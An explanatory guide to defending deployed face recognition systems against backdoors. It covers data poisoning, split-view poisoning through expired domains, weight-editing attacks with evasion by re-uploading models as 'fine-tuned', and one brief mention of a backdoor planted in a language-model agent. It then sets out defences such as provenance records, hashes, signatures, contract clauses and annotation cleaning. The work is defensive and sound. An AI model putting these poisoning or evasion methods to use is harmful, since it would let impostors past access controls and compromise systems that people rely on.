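# Protecting deployed face recognition systems against backdoors

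## How a face recognition system works and what a backdoor does to it

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it to confirm who is opening an app, and employers and border authorities use it to decide whom to let through. Some systems check whether a person is who they claim to be, which is called authentication or 1:1 matching. Others search for a person in a gallery of enrolled people, which is called identification or 1:n matching. Modern systems rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights fitted to example images during training.

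A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, and then it does what the attacker wants. In a face recognition system, that usually means letting in the wrong person.

### From camera to decision

A typical system runs three neural networks in sequence, with some ordinary geometry in between. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built and attacked twenty versions of such a system, and their set-up is convenient to follow.

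The camera image first goes to the face detector at 640 by 640 pixels. For each face, the detector outputs a box (four numbers) and the positions of five landmarks on the eyes, nose and mouth (ten numbers). An alignment step, a geometric operation with no learned parameters, then rotates, scales and shifts the face so that the eyes are always 30% and 70% of the way across the picture and a third of the way down. The last network receives a 112-by-112-pixel image, in which the eyes are about 34 and 78 pixels from the left edge. Alignment removes differences of pose that are unrelated to identity, but it also makes every later step depend on the landmarks being right.

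Next comes the liveness check, or antispoofer. It takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop and scores it as a live person or as a photo, replay or mask. If the face passes, the feature extractor turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. At enrolment the system stores this list as the person's template. At every later visit it computes a fresh embedding and compares the two by cosine similarity:

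$$\frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert} \ge \delta$$

Here *e* is the new embedding, *t* is the stored template, *e · t* is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the double bars denote the length of each vector. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system declares a match when the result is at least the threshold δ.

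For example, suppose embeddings have three numbers instead of 512, the template is (2, 1, 2), and the threshold δ is 0.5. A new image gives (2, 2, 1). Both vectors have length 3 and their dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89, and the system accepts. Another visitor's image gives (2, −2, 1), which also has length 3. Its dot product with the template is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44, and the system refuses.

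The designer picks the threshold δ after training. A higher threshold admits fewer impostors (a lower false acceptance rate) but rejects more legitimate users (a higher false rejection rate). For a clean MobileFaceNet, a small extractor meant for phones, Le Roux and colleagues measured a false rejection rate of 7.3% with the threshold set to admit one impostor attempt in 1,000, and 15.3% with it set to admit one in 10,000.

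Their systems are "unconstrained", meaning that they work on faces captured in places like a street or a doorway, at any angle and in any light, unlike a passport photo. Such a system has to tolerate shadows, hats and glasses, so a defender has little basis for rejecting a face merely because something about it looks odd.

### Training on some people to recognise others

Much of the older backdoor research treated face recognition as a closed-set problem, in which the network picks a person from a fixed list. Adding someone to the list requires retraining. Deployed systems mostly need open-set recognition, where the people who enrol never appeared in the training data. The extractor has to map any face, including a stranger's, so that images of one person lie close together and images of different people lie apart. A defence designed for a fixed list of identities may not work on an open-set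 extractor, so it helps to check which kind an experiment used.

Engineers train an open-set extractor on a closed-set task. They attach a temporary classification layer to the network and train both to identify the people in the training data. One widely used dataset, MS1MV2, has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. For this dataset, the temporary layer has one column of 512 weights per person, or about 43.5 million weights in total. During training, each column comes to act as a centre for that person's embeddings.

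Ordinary classification training leaves the clusters too loose for strangers. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, tightened them with a margin. ArcFace is one of several "large-margin" losses, a loss being the number that training tries to make small. For a single image it is

$$L = -\log\frac{A}{A+B},\qquad A=\exp\bigl(s\cos(\varphi+m)\bigr),\qquad B=\sum_{k}\exp\bigl(s\cos\theta_k\bigr)$$

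and training works on the average of *L* over a batch of images. *A* is the score for the correct person, and φ is the angle between the image's embedding and that person's centre. *B* adds up the scores for everyone else in the dataset, where θ<sub>k</sub> is the angle between the embedding and the centre of person *k*. The function exp raises the number *e*, here the base of natural logarithms, to the power in the brackets. The scale *s* (64 in the paper) sharpens the contrast between scores, and *m* is the margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees.

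The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the correct person, and the loss falls as that share approaches 1. Without *m*, the loss would be small once an image lay somewhat nearer its own centre than any other. Adding *m* makes the formula score every image as if it lay 29 degrees further from its own centre than it does. An image at 30 degrees counts as one at 59, and its cosine drops from 0.87 to 0.52. The loss is then small only if all the other centres lie well over 59 degrees from the image, so training pulls each person's images together and opens gaps between people. These gaps carry over to people who were not in the training data.

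The temporary layer has no use after training because its columns describe 85,000 people who will probably never stand in front of this camera. Deng and colleagues keep only the embedding network for testing, and deployed systems do the same.

### What a backdoor changes

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a successful backdoor by two conditions. The compromised network must score about as well as a clean one on ordinary test data, and it must misbehave with high probability when the trigger appears. That probability is called the attack success rate.

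The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning: the attacker alters part of the training data and lets normal training do the rest. The poison rate is the number of altered images divided by the number of all training images. Le Roux and colleagues write the alteration of a single image as

$$x' = (1-M)\otimes x + \alpha\, M\otimes T + (1-\alpha)\, M\otimes x$$

where *x* is the clean image, *T* the trigger, and *M* a mask with 1 at every pixel that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere; ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The number α sets the opacity. A patch trigger has a small mask. Theirs for extractors was a 15-by-15-pixel square of noise, under 2% of the image, at full opacity. A diffuse trigger covers the whole face or image, and theirs was a faint wave pattern at an opacity of 0.3.

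Triggers can be physical as well as digital. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2021) tested seven physical objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a pair of ordinary reading glasses as the trigger in an experiment. The system recognised different people wearing them as the same target person, and a different pair of glasses had no effect.

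In poison-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger on images of many people and relabels them all as one target identity. The network learns to use the trigger because it predicts the label better than the face does. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on images of the target identity and leaves the labels correct, so someone who checks labels against faces finds nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images in a training set of roughly 600,000, or under 0.01%, to reach an attack success rate above 90%. They attacked a closed-set classifier, so the figure does not carry over directly to open-set extractors.

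The poisoned identity still has an effect after the temporary layer is removed, because training has already changed the extractor, which now maps any face wearing the trigger to the same region of the embedding space. This is the All-to-One backdoor. It matches trigger-wearers only with each other, so the attacker needs an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger. A backdoor that matched trigger-wearers with people who had enrolled normally would be far more dangerous, but Le Roux and colleagues never got such an attack above a 15.2% success rate.

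The detector and the liveness check can also be backdoored, and one compromised network can be enough to let an impostor through the whole system. A backdoored detector can report a face where there is only a printed pattern, or shift the landmarks so that alignment produces a crooked face. A backdoored liveness check can accept a photograph as a live person. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) demonstrates this through data poisoning in experiments on public datasets.

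### Adversarial examples and ordinary spoofs

Two other kinds of attack can look like a backdoor attack at the camera. One is the presentation attack. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems*, a briefing for the Alan Turing Institute (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), classes printed photos, video replays and masks as attacks of this kind. In these ordinary spoofs, the attacker imitates a particular enrolled person, and every network in the chain is as its maker intended. The remedy is a better liveness check.

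An adversarial example also leaves the networks unchanged. The attacker computes a small change to the input that pushes the output over a decision boundary, often by solving an optimisation problem against the model or a similar one. The attacker is searching for a weakness the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker picks a pattern first and then makes the network respond to it. Retraining from clean data therefore removes a backdoor, but the retrained network will still have adversarial examples.

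In practice, the line between backdoors and other weaknesses is less sharp than in the definitions, because a network from a clean supply chain can still behave as if it had a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues also tested FIBA, a mask pattern optimised on clean extractors. It gives everyone who wears it a similar embedding, which has the effect of an All-to-One backdoor without any tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a research programme of the US intelligence community, describes "natural" trojans. These are shortcuts that a network learns from flawed data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit them much like a planted trigger.

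### Ways in

Third-party data is the most accessible route for planting a backdoor. Large image collections are often spread across many web domains, some of which expire. As Reese and colleagues explain, an attacker can buy an expired domain and serve altered images to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

Outsourced training gives an attacker more control, because a dishonest contractor chooses the data, the labels, the loss function and every training setting, and the customer sees only the finished model. Guo and colleagues call this full control.

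Downloaded weights carry the same risk, and the buyer may not even know who trained them. A recent attack called BadBone plants a backdoor in a general-purpose image network (Help Net Security, *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, 2026). The backdoor stays inactive until a user adapts the network to a new task through prompt learning, a method that takes little computation. Two well-known scanners rated all six poisoned models as clean. After adaptation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. The tests used standard image tasks, not faces.

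Insiders can also plant backdoors. Chen and colleagues point out that one member of a data collection team can slip in the few dozen images their attack needs. Someone with access to the stored model can plant a backdoor without touching the training data, and an outsider could get the same access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Schneier (2023), in *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*, highlighted an attack that uses a direct formula to edit only the last layer's weights. According to the abstract, which Vumetric (2023) reprinted under the same title, the altered system fails to recognise chosen people, or confuses chosen pairs, with almost no effect on anyone else. The chosen person's own face is the trigger. Microsoft researchers have since planted a backdoor in a language-model agent by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (Help Net Security,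 *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes an attack that uses the chip as well as the network. The network only signals that the trigger is present, and a malicious circuit in the chip changes the answer, so the software passes every test when run on other hardware.

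### Why test accuracy reveals nothing

If no image in an accuracy test contains the trigger, the backdoor's hidden behaviour never runs and can't lower the score. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark, has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and an attacker only needs to choose a trigger that appears in none of the photographs.

Accuracy tests do not reliably reveal a backdoor. The clean MobileFaceNet of Le Roux and colleagues scored 99.6% on LFW. A backdoored copy scored 99.5%, yet it matched different people wearing the trigger 100% of the time. Stricter measures are no more reliable. At a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, the same backdoor raised MobileFaceNet's false rejection rate from 7.3% to 8.5%, but lowered that of another extractor, GhostFaceNet, from 16.7% to 14.5%. The backdoored copies had extra training, which may explain the improvement. A buyer also usually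 has no clean copy to compare with.

A backdoor can also leave a liveness check's normal performance intact. The equal error rate of AENet, a liveness check, was 2.8% without a backdoor and 2.2% with one triggered by glasses. (This is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.) The backdoored version accepted every spoof attempt with those glasses. *FIDA* (2026) describes a backdoor in face encoders that learn from unlabelled images. It also preserves normal performance, and it evades several defences designed to find backdoors.

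### The record of real incidents

There is no publicly known case of a neural backdoor in a deployed face recognition system. In 2019 the University of Chicago's *Computer scientists design method to close backdoors in AI based security* reported no documented criminal cases. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers in AI models of any kind "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique.

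This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator who judges a model by its accuracy would not notice a backdoor, scanners miss some backdoors, and Microsoft's statement covers only one technique. Still, seven years without reports is some evidence that the risk is low, and a defender with a small budget can reasonably put other threats first.

The closest things to a real case are two demonstrations by researchers. In the first, researchers found 54 Android apps whose models were vulnerable to a backdoor attack, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists face authentication among the uses of those apps. A later study, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models to attack.

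Criminals and cheats have got past face recognition by simpler means than backdoors. From 2018, two people in China fed a hijacked camera stream to the Shanghai tax office's system and collected $77 million through fake invoices (AVID, 2023). Local government employees in Wenzhou used printed masks to clock in for absent colleagues, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). When consumer associations tested 30 smart lock models, three face recognition locks opened for a photograph (OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026)). Someone who can get in with a photograph has little reason to compromise a supplier months ahead, unless they want lasting, unnoticed access for anyone who wears the trigger. Backdoors will probably become more attractive to other attackers as liveness checks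 improve.

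## Establishing where data and models came from

Most ways of planting a backdoor depend on something the defender got from someone else, whether photographs, labels, a pretrained network, or a contractor's finished model. The defender's first job is therefore to establish provenance, the documented origin and history of each dataset and model. This work is mostly record-keeping, plus some standard cryptography. It can show who had the chance to tamper with a file, and it makes later tampering easy to spot, but it can't show that the file is clean.

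### An inventory of the parts

An operator can't check the origin of a component it doesn't know it has, so the first step is a list of every dataset, pretrained network and software component in the system. Even a research system needs several entries. This is a partial inventory for one of the twenty that Le Roux and colleagues built:

| Stage | Network or tool | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Face detector | RetinaFace, built on MobileNetV1 | WIDER-Face |
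| Alignment | Kornia, an image-processing library | None |
| Liveness check | AENet | CelebA-Spoof |
| Feature extractor | MobileFaceNet | MS1MV2, from the face.EvoLVe library |

For each entry, the defender should record where the file came from, who fetched it and when, the exact version, the licence, and any earlier dataset or model it was derived from. That last item matters because a backdoored model can be derived from a reputable one. Le Roux and colleagues made their backdoored extractors by training clean ones further on poisoned data.

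Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one safeguard among several, but consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet all its outside data and models. An organisation with an inventory can at least concentrate on the entries whose origins are least well established.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

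Suppose a company takes 100,000 photographs of volunteers in March and hashes each one the same day. In June an intruder gets into the storage server and pastes a trigger onto 50 of the images. Before training in July, the company recomputes the hashes, finds 50 mismatches, and restores those images from a backup.

Suppose the photographer was the attacker, and 50 of the images already contained the trigger when the company hashed them in March. Every hash would still match in July and at every later check, because a matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since it was hashed, not that it was free of triggers at the time.

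A digital signature identifies who signed a model file. The supplier computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that only the supplier should have, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the file is exactly the one signed with that key, but not that the supplier trained the model on clean data or that nobody has stolen the key. If a dishonest employee poisons a model before the supplier signs and releases it, the signature will still be valid.

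The buyer should obtain the public key through a different channel from the model, since someone who can replace the model on a download page can also replace a key published beside it. The system should check the signature each time it loads the model, because an insider with access to the stored file can alter it after delivery.

### Poisoning a dataset by buying web domains

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses with a label for each, and users download the pictures from the original websites. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can poison the dataset by changing the pictures at those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because later users get a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

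They looked for domains that had expired, and priced the ones for sale. Three of the datasets they examined consist of faces, each labelled with the name of one person:

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month | Hashes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 | No |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 | Yes |
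| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 | Yes, added later |

For $1,000, the researchers could have taken control of about 4,400 images in VGG Face, 610 in FaceScrub and 190 in PubFig. For $60, they could have taken control of about 40,000 images (0.01%) in LAION-400M, a general collection of captioned pictures.

To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, they bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted an internet address as a full download only if it fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and made few unrelated requests. Across all the datasets, they counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. (They served error messages instead.)

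Le Roux and colleagues found that an extractor reliably learned an All-to-One backdoor when 0.05% of the training images were altered, and failed to learn it at 0.01%. All three of the buyable shares in the table are above 0.05%. But those experiments used poison-label poisoning, with all the altered images under one target identity, and a domain buyer can't edit the labels. The buyer can get the same effect by serving any face at an address listed under a given name, but needs enough addresses under that name. VGG Face has roughly 1,000 images per person, or 0.04% of the total, so even an attacker who controlled every picture of one person would fall a little short of 0.05%. That threshold depended on training settings such as batch size, so it isn't a safe limit, but I would not read the table as showing what a backdoor costs.

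Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of such poisoning on a model that links images with captions, not on face recognition. They replaced 1,000 training images (0.00025% of the data) and left the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Causing an error on one specific picture is easier than creating a trigger that works on anyone.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC3M, a captioned dataset for which they had the original images, one domain had a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was a domain speculator serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample from LAION-400M either.

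### Why publishing hashes is not enough

A publisher can stop split-view poisoning completely by listing a SHA-256 hash beside each address, provided that the user's download program discards any picture that doesn't match. FaceScrub and PubFig both supply hashes but have no official download program. For each dataset, Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts and found one that could check the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate verification step.

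Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A perceptual hash tolerates such small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches.

A company that trains face models can avoid most of this trouble by keeping one copy of the images, hashing it, and always training from that copy. It should hash each image as it arrives, because the domains hosting the images can expire while the publisher is still assembling the dataset. COYO-700M, another captioned dataset, took nearly a year to collect. On the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for under $1,000.

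Even early hashing does not prevent frontrunning, the second attack in the paper. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot captures the page. Moderators soon undo the edit, but it remains in the snapshot and would pass a hash check. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, before allowing for countermeasures such as blocking the attacker's IP address. Finding bad images that were in a dataset from the start requires screening the images themselves, which is part of cleaning and training.

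### MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset without an owner

Much current face recognition research relies on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset that Microsoft researchers released in 2016 (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, *MS-Celeb-1M*) and Microsoft withdrew in 2019. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that it held about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, gathered from the web. Many of these people were journalists, artists and academics who would not call themselves celebrities. The labels were noisy, and Deng and colleagues produced a "semi-automatic" refinement, MS1MV2, which kept a little over half of the images.

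Microsoft took the dataset's website down in April 2019, days after critical reports about privacy and about who was using the images. It gave little explanation, telling one reporter that the research challenge was over. In another statement, relayed by Fortune (2019), it said the site was run by an employee who had since left the company, so people with questions about the data no longer had an obvious person to ask.

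The MS-Celeb-1M images kept circulating. By June 2019 a copy was on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, where a Chinese AI company was doing most of the distribution. Harvey describes a competition at a leading vision conference that October which offered a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) sampled a fifth of the papers citing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and found 54 uses in papers from 2020. They also found 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 18 of which released their models under commercial licences, although the dataset's original licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution.

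*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training datasets, listed MS-Celeb-1M as no longer available from its authors but its refined version, MS1MV2, as still available. Google Dataset Search shows another copy of MS1MV2, which a private user put on Kaggle and updated in December 2024. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (September 2026) trains on MS1MV2, as do Le Roux and colleagues in their study of backdoors. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (November 2026) uses a public model trained on Glint360K, a larger dataset that extends MS1MV2.

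I know of no evidence that anyone has poisoned any of these copies, but a user has no good way to check. The file-sharing software behind the torrent checks every piece against a hash, so each downloader gets exactly what the uploader offered. This check can't establish that the uploader's copy matches what Microsoft published, and Microsoft no longer hosts an original to compare it with. The training data for a model trained on Glint360K has gone through at least three rounds of collecting or editing by different groups, and the model file contains no record of them.

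The usual check on a downloaded model, reproducing its published accuracy, is also weak. *Contamination at the Operating Point* validates its public model this way, matching the published 99.82% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. This is a sensible way to catch a corrupted or mislabelled file, but it would not catch a backdoor.

Using synthetic faces is one way to reduce reliance on training data of uncertain origin. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.5% for the best publicly available synthetic dataset, against 94.7% for CASIA-WebFace, an older and fairly small collection of real photographs. A company that generates its own training faces knows where each image came from. But most generators are neural networks trained on real faces, so the generator and its training data also belong in the inventory.

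### Tampering with a finished model

Even if a supplier has solved all of these problems and every training image is clean, an attacker can still alter the model afterwards, as in the last-layer attack that Schneier highlighted. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) devised that attack and tested it on a FaceNet extractor.

Backdoors that each hid one of ten celebrities made the model fail to match two pictures of that celebrity 97.0% to 98.3% of the time. A backdoor that merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson made the model match the two 98.5% of the time. Accuracy on everyone else usually fell by less than 0.05%. Hiding all ten in the same model lowered the success rate for each by at most about one percentage point, so several attackers could tamper with one model without knowing about each other.

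Merging is the more worrying result for access control, since one person could then use the other's passport. But it is more limited than a trigger anyone can wear, because the attacker must choose the two people in advance and have photographs of both.

Checking the training data would not reveal this. Checking the file against the original developer's signature would, if the developer had signed the model. But Zehavi and colleagues describe an obvious way to avoid detection. The attacker downloads a public model, alters it, and uploads it again as a "fine-tuned" version. Fine-tuning, which often changes only the last layers, also changes the file's hash, so a different hash would not seem suspicious to the buyer. The researchers found a numerical test that detects the basic form of their attack, and then a variant that evades the test.

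A record of who trained each model, and on which data, helps establish where the model came from. For each training run, the developer logs the hash of the dataset, the hash of the starting weights, the code version, the settings, the person responsible, and the hash of the resulting model. Each run's starting hash should match the previous run's final hash, so a mismatch shows that someone changed the model between runs. If a seller claims to have fine-tuned a public model, the buyer can ask for the log and repeat the run. The result will rarely match bit for bit, because training on graphics processors involves some randomness, but if the last layer behaves quite differently on the claimed data, the seller should explain why. A dishonest developer can also write a false log. Repeating the run is the only check here that doesn't rely on the developer's honesty, and it takes a lot of computing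 for a large extractor.

### One supplier or several

Buying the detector, the liveness check and the extractor from different companies seems a sensible precaution. Le Roux and colleagues reason that an attack using backdoors in two or more networks is harder because the attacker has to compromise a source for each one, but they did not test this.

The arithmetic is less friendly than the intuition. Say that each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With one supplier for all three networks, there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls everything. With three suppliers, the chance that an attacker controls everything drops to one in a million, but the chance of at least one bad network rises to about 3%. And one can be enough. In the worst case that Le Roux and colleagues measured for the system in the inventory above, a backdoored detector with two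 clean networks behind it had a survival rate of 93.4%. (The survival rate is the attack success rate over the whole system, after every stage has had its chance to stop the input.)

Using separate suppliers helps only where the clean networks would stop the attack. The same experiments provide slight evidence that they can. A patch trigger that fooled a backdoored extractor 97.8% of the time got through the whole system only 19.8% of the time, because the clean liveness check rejected about four in five of the triggered faces. However, the paper also lists a 96% false rejection rate for that check on ordinary live faces, so it may have been rejecting nearly every face, whether or not it carried the trigger.

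On balance, I would use separate suppliers only if the buyer can vet each one as thoroughly as it would have vetted a single one. The buyer should also check that the suppliers are really independent, because two companies that fine-tune the same public model count as one source for this purpose.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the main binding text, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour (European Commission, *Article 15*). Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which the Act defines as the manipulation of pretrained components used in training. These two categories cover most of the attacks described here. The article doesn't specify which measures count, and "where appropriate" leaves much to the developer's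 judgement.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July and postponed them. For the listed high-risk uses, which include biometrics, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to put the necessary standards and support in place. The Act binds developers who sell into the EU wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

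Many face recognition systems will be exempt from these duties. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses, as adopted in 2024, covers remote identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The list therefore includes a camera that searches a crowd for enrolled faces, but generally not a phone lock or a bank's 1:1 check. For systems on the list, the developer must also document the origin of the training data, and the operator must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

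Three other documents from 2025 are voluntary unless a contract or another law makes them binding:

- NIST, the US standards agency, published a new edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March. It defines backdoor poisoning and supply-chain attacks and discusses defences and their limits. It is a shared vocabulary, and sets no requirements.
- *AI Data Security*, guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, followed in May. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes and signing data, and discusses split-view poisoning by name.
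- ETSI, a European standards body, issued baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. They ask developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, to document where public training data came from, and to carry out security testing before release.

None of the four specifically requires a test for backdoors. A developer could meet ETSI's testing requirement with a security assessment that doesn't include a search for triggers, so a buyer who wants a backdoor test has to ask for one.

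### Contract clauses to ask for

A flat guarantee that a model "contains no backdoor" is worth less than it looks, because an honest supplier who built on a public model can't know whether it is true. Clauses that oblige the supplier to disclose, keep and hand over specific things are easier to check and to enforce:

- The supplier lists every dataset, starting model and software component behind each network, names its subcontractors, and gives notice before changing any of them.
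- The supplier hashes training data on collection, keeps the data and the hashes for the life of the product, and states which datasets it obtained from third parties or from withdrawn sources.
- The supplier signs every model file, including updates, and delivers its public key separately.
- For any fine-tuned model, the supplier provides the training log and the unmodified starting model, so that the buyer can compare the two.
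- The supplier certifies that it knows of no compromised data or components in the product. The 2025 joint guidance suggests that buyers ask for something similar.
- The buyer, or a laboratory it appoints, may test the model for backdoors with full access to the weights. Standard licences often prohibit this kind of inspection, so the contract has to permit it expressly.
- The supplier reports a suspected compromise of its data, signing keys or staff accounts within a fixed number of days, and pays for retraining from verified data if a model turns out to be backdoored.

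Access to the weights is likely to be the hardest to get, since they are the supplier's main asset. Testing on the supplier's premises or through an independent laboratory is a reasonable compromise. A buyer who takes a free model from a public repository has nobody to negotiate with, and the licence usually disclaims all liability. That buyer has to do the supplier's share of this work or retrain the model on data it can vouch for.

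## Cleaning the training data of the face detector and the liveness check

Hashes and signatures can't detect an image that was poisoned before the developer received it, so a developer who trains on outside data also has to examine the data. For the face detector and the liveness check, it makes sense to start with the annotations, because the best-documented attacks on these networks depend on false ones. A developer can catch false annotations by comparing them with the output of another detector or liveness model, or by having a person review them.

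### How an attacker poisons a detector's data

*Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates two kinds of backdoor. In a Face Generation Attack, the attacker pastes a trigger, such as a blue-bordered square of noise, at a random place in a training image and adds an annotation labeling it as a face. The annotation's bounding box fits the square exactly, and its five landmarks are evenly spaced. In a Landmark Shift Attack, the attacker puts the trigger on every real face in the image and rotates the annotated landmarks by 30 degrees. The detector learns to report a tilted face wherever it finds the trigger.

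Both attacks worked on two detector networks without hurting ordinary accuracy, with success rates of up to 99.5% for fake faces and 99.6% for shifted landmarks. A fake-face pattern printed on paper also consistently produced a detection, but a printed landmark trigger made the landmarks flicker between right and wrong positions.

The attacks that failed are more useful to a defender than those that succeeded. At a poison rate of 1%, the lowest of the three tested (1%, 5% and 10%), the landmark attack failed in every setting but one, a large opaque patch that reached 58.1%. The fake-face attack still worked at 1% with strong triggers, but much less well with small or faint ones. An extractor learned a backdoor at a poison rate of only 0.05%.

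An attacker who poisons 5% of the roughly 12,900 training images in WIDER-Face has to hide about 645 altered images. If a reviewer inspects 100 randomly chosen images with the supplied annotations drawn on them, the chance that at least one is altered is 99.4% at a 5% poison rate and 63% at 1%. Cleaning can miss some altered images and still stop the attack, as long as it lowers the poison rate below what the attack needs, which varies with the trigger and the training settings.

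### Comparing the annotations with other detectors

In *SoK*, Le Roux and colleagues advise developers to run an ensemble of off-the-shelf detectors over any training set and remove the images whose annotations and predictions are inconsistent. They suggest MTCNN, an older detector that runs three small networks in turn. The face-detection paper suggests Dlib, a widely used toolkit. Neither paper reports a test of this advice or sets out detailed steps, but ordinary practice for finding annotation errors suggests a procedure:

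1. Choose two or three detectors from different teams, trained on different data if possible, and enter them in the inventory.
2. Run each one over every training image. Reduce their landmarks to the same five points, since Dlib can output more than sixty.
3. Match the supplied boxes with the predicted ones. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A value of 0.5 or more counts as a match.
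4. For each matched pair, measure the distance between the supplied and the predicted landmarks.
5. Flag every supplied box that no reference detector finds, since it may be a fake face, and every face whose landmarks are too far off.
6. Have people review the flagged images, starting with the largest disagreements, and remove or re-annotate the ones they confirm as wrong.

*ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) automates the ranking of images by how well their boxes are labelled. It can use any trained detector to score each image, and looks for missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes. Landmarks would need a separate score.

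Some checks don't need a second detector. Le Roux and colleagues propose geometric rules: the eyes should be above the nose and the mouth corners below it, the eyes should not be too close to the top of the box, and the mouth should line up with the centre of the box. These rules would catch another attack they tried, which taught a detector to swap the left eye with the left mouth corner and succeeded 78.1% of the time. A developer can also search for large groups of annotations with identical proportions, which would appear if an attacker spaced the landmarks evenly. The attacker could avoid this by copying landmarks from real faces.

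### A worked example of the landmark threshold

A clean detector put the landmarks on ordinary faces an average of 13.8 units from their correct positions. A backdoored detector put them 150.2 units away on faces with a patch trigger and 125.7 units away on faces with a diffuse trigger. The unit is presumably pixels in a 640-by-640 image. A threshold of 82, halfway between 13.8 and 150.2, seems likely to separate most altered annotations from unaltered ones.

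Suppose it flags 95% of the 645 altered images in a set of 12,900, and 2% of the others. Reviewers then receive 613 altered images and 245 unaltered ones. If they remove all 613, 32 altered images remain, a poison rate of 0.26%. That is well below the 1% at which the landmark attack nearly always failed.

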